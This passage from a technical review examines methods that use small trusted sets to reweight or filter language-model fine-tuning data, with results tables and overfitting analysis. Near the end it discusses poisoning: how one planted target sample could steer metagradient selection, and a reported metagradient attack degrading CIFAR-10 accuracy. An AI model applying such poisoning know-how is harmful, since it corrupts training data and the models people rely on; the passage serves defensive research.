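To save memory, their experiments leave out the second copy and treat its loss as zero. If the model changes little during a pass through the data, then by the same algebra as before, an example's score falls whenever its loss $\ell_i$ is above the weighted average $\sum_j w_j\ell_j$. With equal weights and losses of 0.5, 1 and 3, only the third example loses weight. It might be an unsafe example or a hard maths problem. Shen and colleagues print three bottom-ranked examples for one model. One explains why someone might train a dog to attack, and the other two are harmless.

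Shen and colleagues kept $\gamma$ below 0.1 in all their experiments, so the ranking model was probably close to one trained on the safe set alone. If so, the weights have little effect on the model that produces them, which limits the repeated feedback that drives overfitting. A much simpler method, ranking examples by their loss after ordinary training on the safe set, might then do nearly as well, but they didn't test this.

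Other features also make overfitting less likely. The main tests had as many safe examples as free scores, while Bao and colleagues had one trusted image for every ten weights. The scores were trained for two or three passes, and the final fine-tuning used the best 80% of examples, weighted equally.

### A random fifth of the data did as well

The main fine-tuning set had 90,000 ordinary instruction examples and 22,000 potentially unsafe ones. The safe set came from the same source as the ordinary examples, so scoring mostly meant separating two sources. The share of data kept, 80%, also happened to be almost exactly the share of ordinary examples. A team that doesn't know how much of its data is unsafe would have to guess what share to keep, although SEAL preserved safety fairly well with any share from 20% to 80%.

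GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on all the data. The table shows how far each win rate exceeds 50%, in percentage points, for Merlinite-7B when a smaller model computes the scores.

| Examples kept | Safety | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Best 80% by SEAL | 19.1 | 5.8 |
| Random 80% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Best 20% by SEAL | 14.2 | 3.3 |
| Random 20% | 15.2 | 2.9 |

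The scores clearly help when keeping 80% of the data, but at 20% random selection did slightly better on safety, even though a random fifth of the data would still contain about 4,400 unsafe examples. Fine-tuning on less data probably changes the model less, whatever the data contains. Ren and colleagues' control with random weights on CIFAR-10 had a similar result.

Shen and colleagues also tested SEAL on a fine-tuning set without deliberately added unsafe examples, using 49,900 examples from another instruction dataset to guide selection. SEAL's average win rate was 51.5%, compared with 50.8% for random selection, so the method made little difference when there was little to remove.

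### Twenty-three samples steering 270,679 counts

Of the three methods, metagradient descent comes closest to the setting with a small trusted set. Engstrom and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, on examples chosen from four instruction datasets. They learned how many copies of each example to include in the training data, rather than a weight for each example.

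Each outer step works as follows.

1. Train a model on the current selection.
2. Compute how the loss on the target samples would change if the run included slightly more of each example at one late training step.
3. For a random 20% of examples, add a copy if this would lower the loss and remove one if it would raise it. No count can go below zero.
4. Start again with a new model.

The update uses only the gradient's sign, so no example can gain more than one copy per step. But a gradient near zero, whose sign could easily be wrong, also changes a count by a full copy.

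The target samples came from the benchmarks MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and BBH, which has 23 difficult reasoning tasks. With one sample per subject or task, there were about 4,700 counts per target sample for MMLU and 11,800 for BBH.

The loss on separate validation samples improved at first, but the gap between it and the loss on the target samples kept widening, and too many steps caused overfitting. Engstrom and colleagues had expected this because there were so many counts and so few samples. The problem Bao and colleagues measured on digits therefore also occurs in language models, although each outer step here starts from a new model and changes the data only coarsely.

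Engstrom and colleagues' main remedies were random subsets and early stopping. Each outer step used a random half of the BBH samples or a random quarter of the MMLU samples, so the sampling error varied between steps, but the same few samples still recurred. They don't report a run without the subsets, so the subsets' effect isn't clear.

To decide when to stop, they used 228 validation samples for MMLU, four times as many as they used to steer the selection, and 46 for BBH, twice as many. They took the three training steps with the lowest validation loss from each run, then picked the one with the highest accuracy on the validation and steering samples combined. They included the steering samples because they considered the validation set too small to rely on alone, but this brings back some of the bias that a validation set is meant to avoid.

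Accuracy was 42.5% on MMLU and 36.7% on BBH, up from 41.2% and 35.2% with training on all the data. The BBH gain amounts to about 14 of the 920 test questions. If the two models differed on a fifth of those questions, with one right and the other wrong, the standard error of the gain would be 1.5 points, as large as the gain itself. The same assumption gives a standard error of 0.3 points on MMLU's 18,721 test questions, so the MMLU gain is much less likely to be chance.

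### Training on the trusted examples directly

A team with reliable examples could train on them directly. SEAL's tests include a similar method, SafeInstr, which adds safety examples equal to 2–3% of the size of the fine-tuning data. The table gives win rates against ordinary fine-tuning on two safety tests, HH (dialogues about being helpful and harmless) and HEx-PHI (harmful requests).

| Method | Llama-3-8B, HH | Llama-3-8B, HEx-PHI | Merlinite-7B, HH | Merlinite-7B, HEx-PHI |
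|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80% | 50.8% | 56.3% | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| SafeInstr | 58.0% | 64.5% | 64.4% | 62.9% |
| SEAL | 60.2% | 69.3% | 76.7% | 61.5% |
| SEAL and SafeInstr | 67.2% | 77.3% | 76.4% | 64.9% |

SEAL did better than SafeInstr in three of the four columns, and combining the two methods gave the best result in three. But SafeInstr used only two or three thousand extra examples, while SEAL used 112,000. The two also used different safety data, so the table doesn't show which method would make better use of the same trusted examples.

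Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied direct training more carefully. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to answer yes-or-no versions of language tasks. A reliable label cost 1 unit, and a weak label from a much smaller model cost 0.1. They trained first on the weak labels and then on the reliable ones, with early stopping in each stage. They counted the validation labels towards the budget, so the comparison avoided the hidden tuning costs described earlier.

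With a budget of about 65 units, buying only weak labels worked best and gave 70% accuracy. With about 257 units, the best mix was 90% weak labels, or roughly 1,200 weak and 135 reliable labels, and accuracy rose to 77%. The best share of weak labels fell to 30% with about 1,025 units and to zero with 4,097. These figures are averages over three tasks.

Buying reliable labels for the examples the model was least certain about after the first stage raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at the 257-unit budget. This agrees with Jain and colleagues' finding that hard examples are better for setting weights.

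Larger models needed fewer reliable labels. On MMLU, 256 to 1,024 labels brought out most of what Llama-3-70B knew, but did not do so reliably for Llama-3-8B. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten labels, although its earlier training may have made MMLU unusually easy for it. Direct training therefore probably becomes more competitive as models improve.

Mallen and Belrose didn't test reweighting. A team could test whether it helps in their mixed case, which has about 135 reliable labels and 1,200 weak ones, by using the reliable labels to weight the weak ones before the second stage. A smaller model's errors are also more realistic than random label flips, because they tend to fall on the same kinds of question.

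For preference data, the closest evidence is the experiment by Qu and colleagues described earlier. Their clean trusted set may not have been representative, so a test with preference data should vary both the number of trusted pairs and how they are chosen.

### Remedies not yet tried at this scale

Normalization, shared weighting functions, fresh steering batches, separate validation data and early stopping each appear in at least one of the three methods. Calian and colleagues also use weight decay and clip the overall gradient, which limits the size of a step but not one sequence's share of it. None of the three uses a prior favouring equal weights, a robust outer loss, clipping of individual steering gradients, median-of-means or differential privacy.

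Some of these would be hard to transfer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an untrained model gives each token a probability of about 0.00002. The gradient of mean absolute error (MAE) with respect to the correct token's logit would then have a magnitude of about 0.00004, compared with nearly 1 under cross-entropy. Ghosh and Lan's theorem also wouldn't apply, because errors in text aren't spread evenly over the vocabulary.

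Rotation is possible, but training DataRater's scoring network five times would take almost as much computation as training three models with one billion parameters each, not counting the computation to train any model on the filtered text.

Planted examples are the largest gap. In metagradient descent on BBH, one planted sample among the 23 target samples would appear in about half of the outer steps and make up about a twelfth of the batch each time. Many counts have gradients near zero, so a small shift could flip the gradients' signs and change each count by a full copy. Engstrom and colleagues also used metagradients to attack ordinary training. By altering a small fraction of the CIFAR-10 training images, they cut accuracy from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack lowered it only to 91%. They didn't attack the target samples, but an attacker could probably use the same derivatives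 to design harmful ones.

Varying the size of the steering set would be much easier. Computing SEAL's scores with a small model took 14 to 20 hours on four GPUs, so repeating this with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples would take at most a few days, plus 13 hours of fine-tuning for each size.
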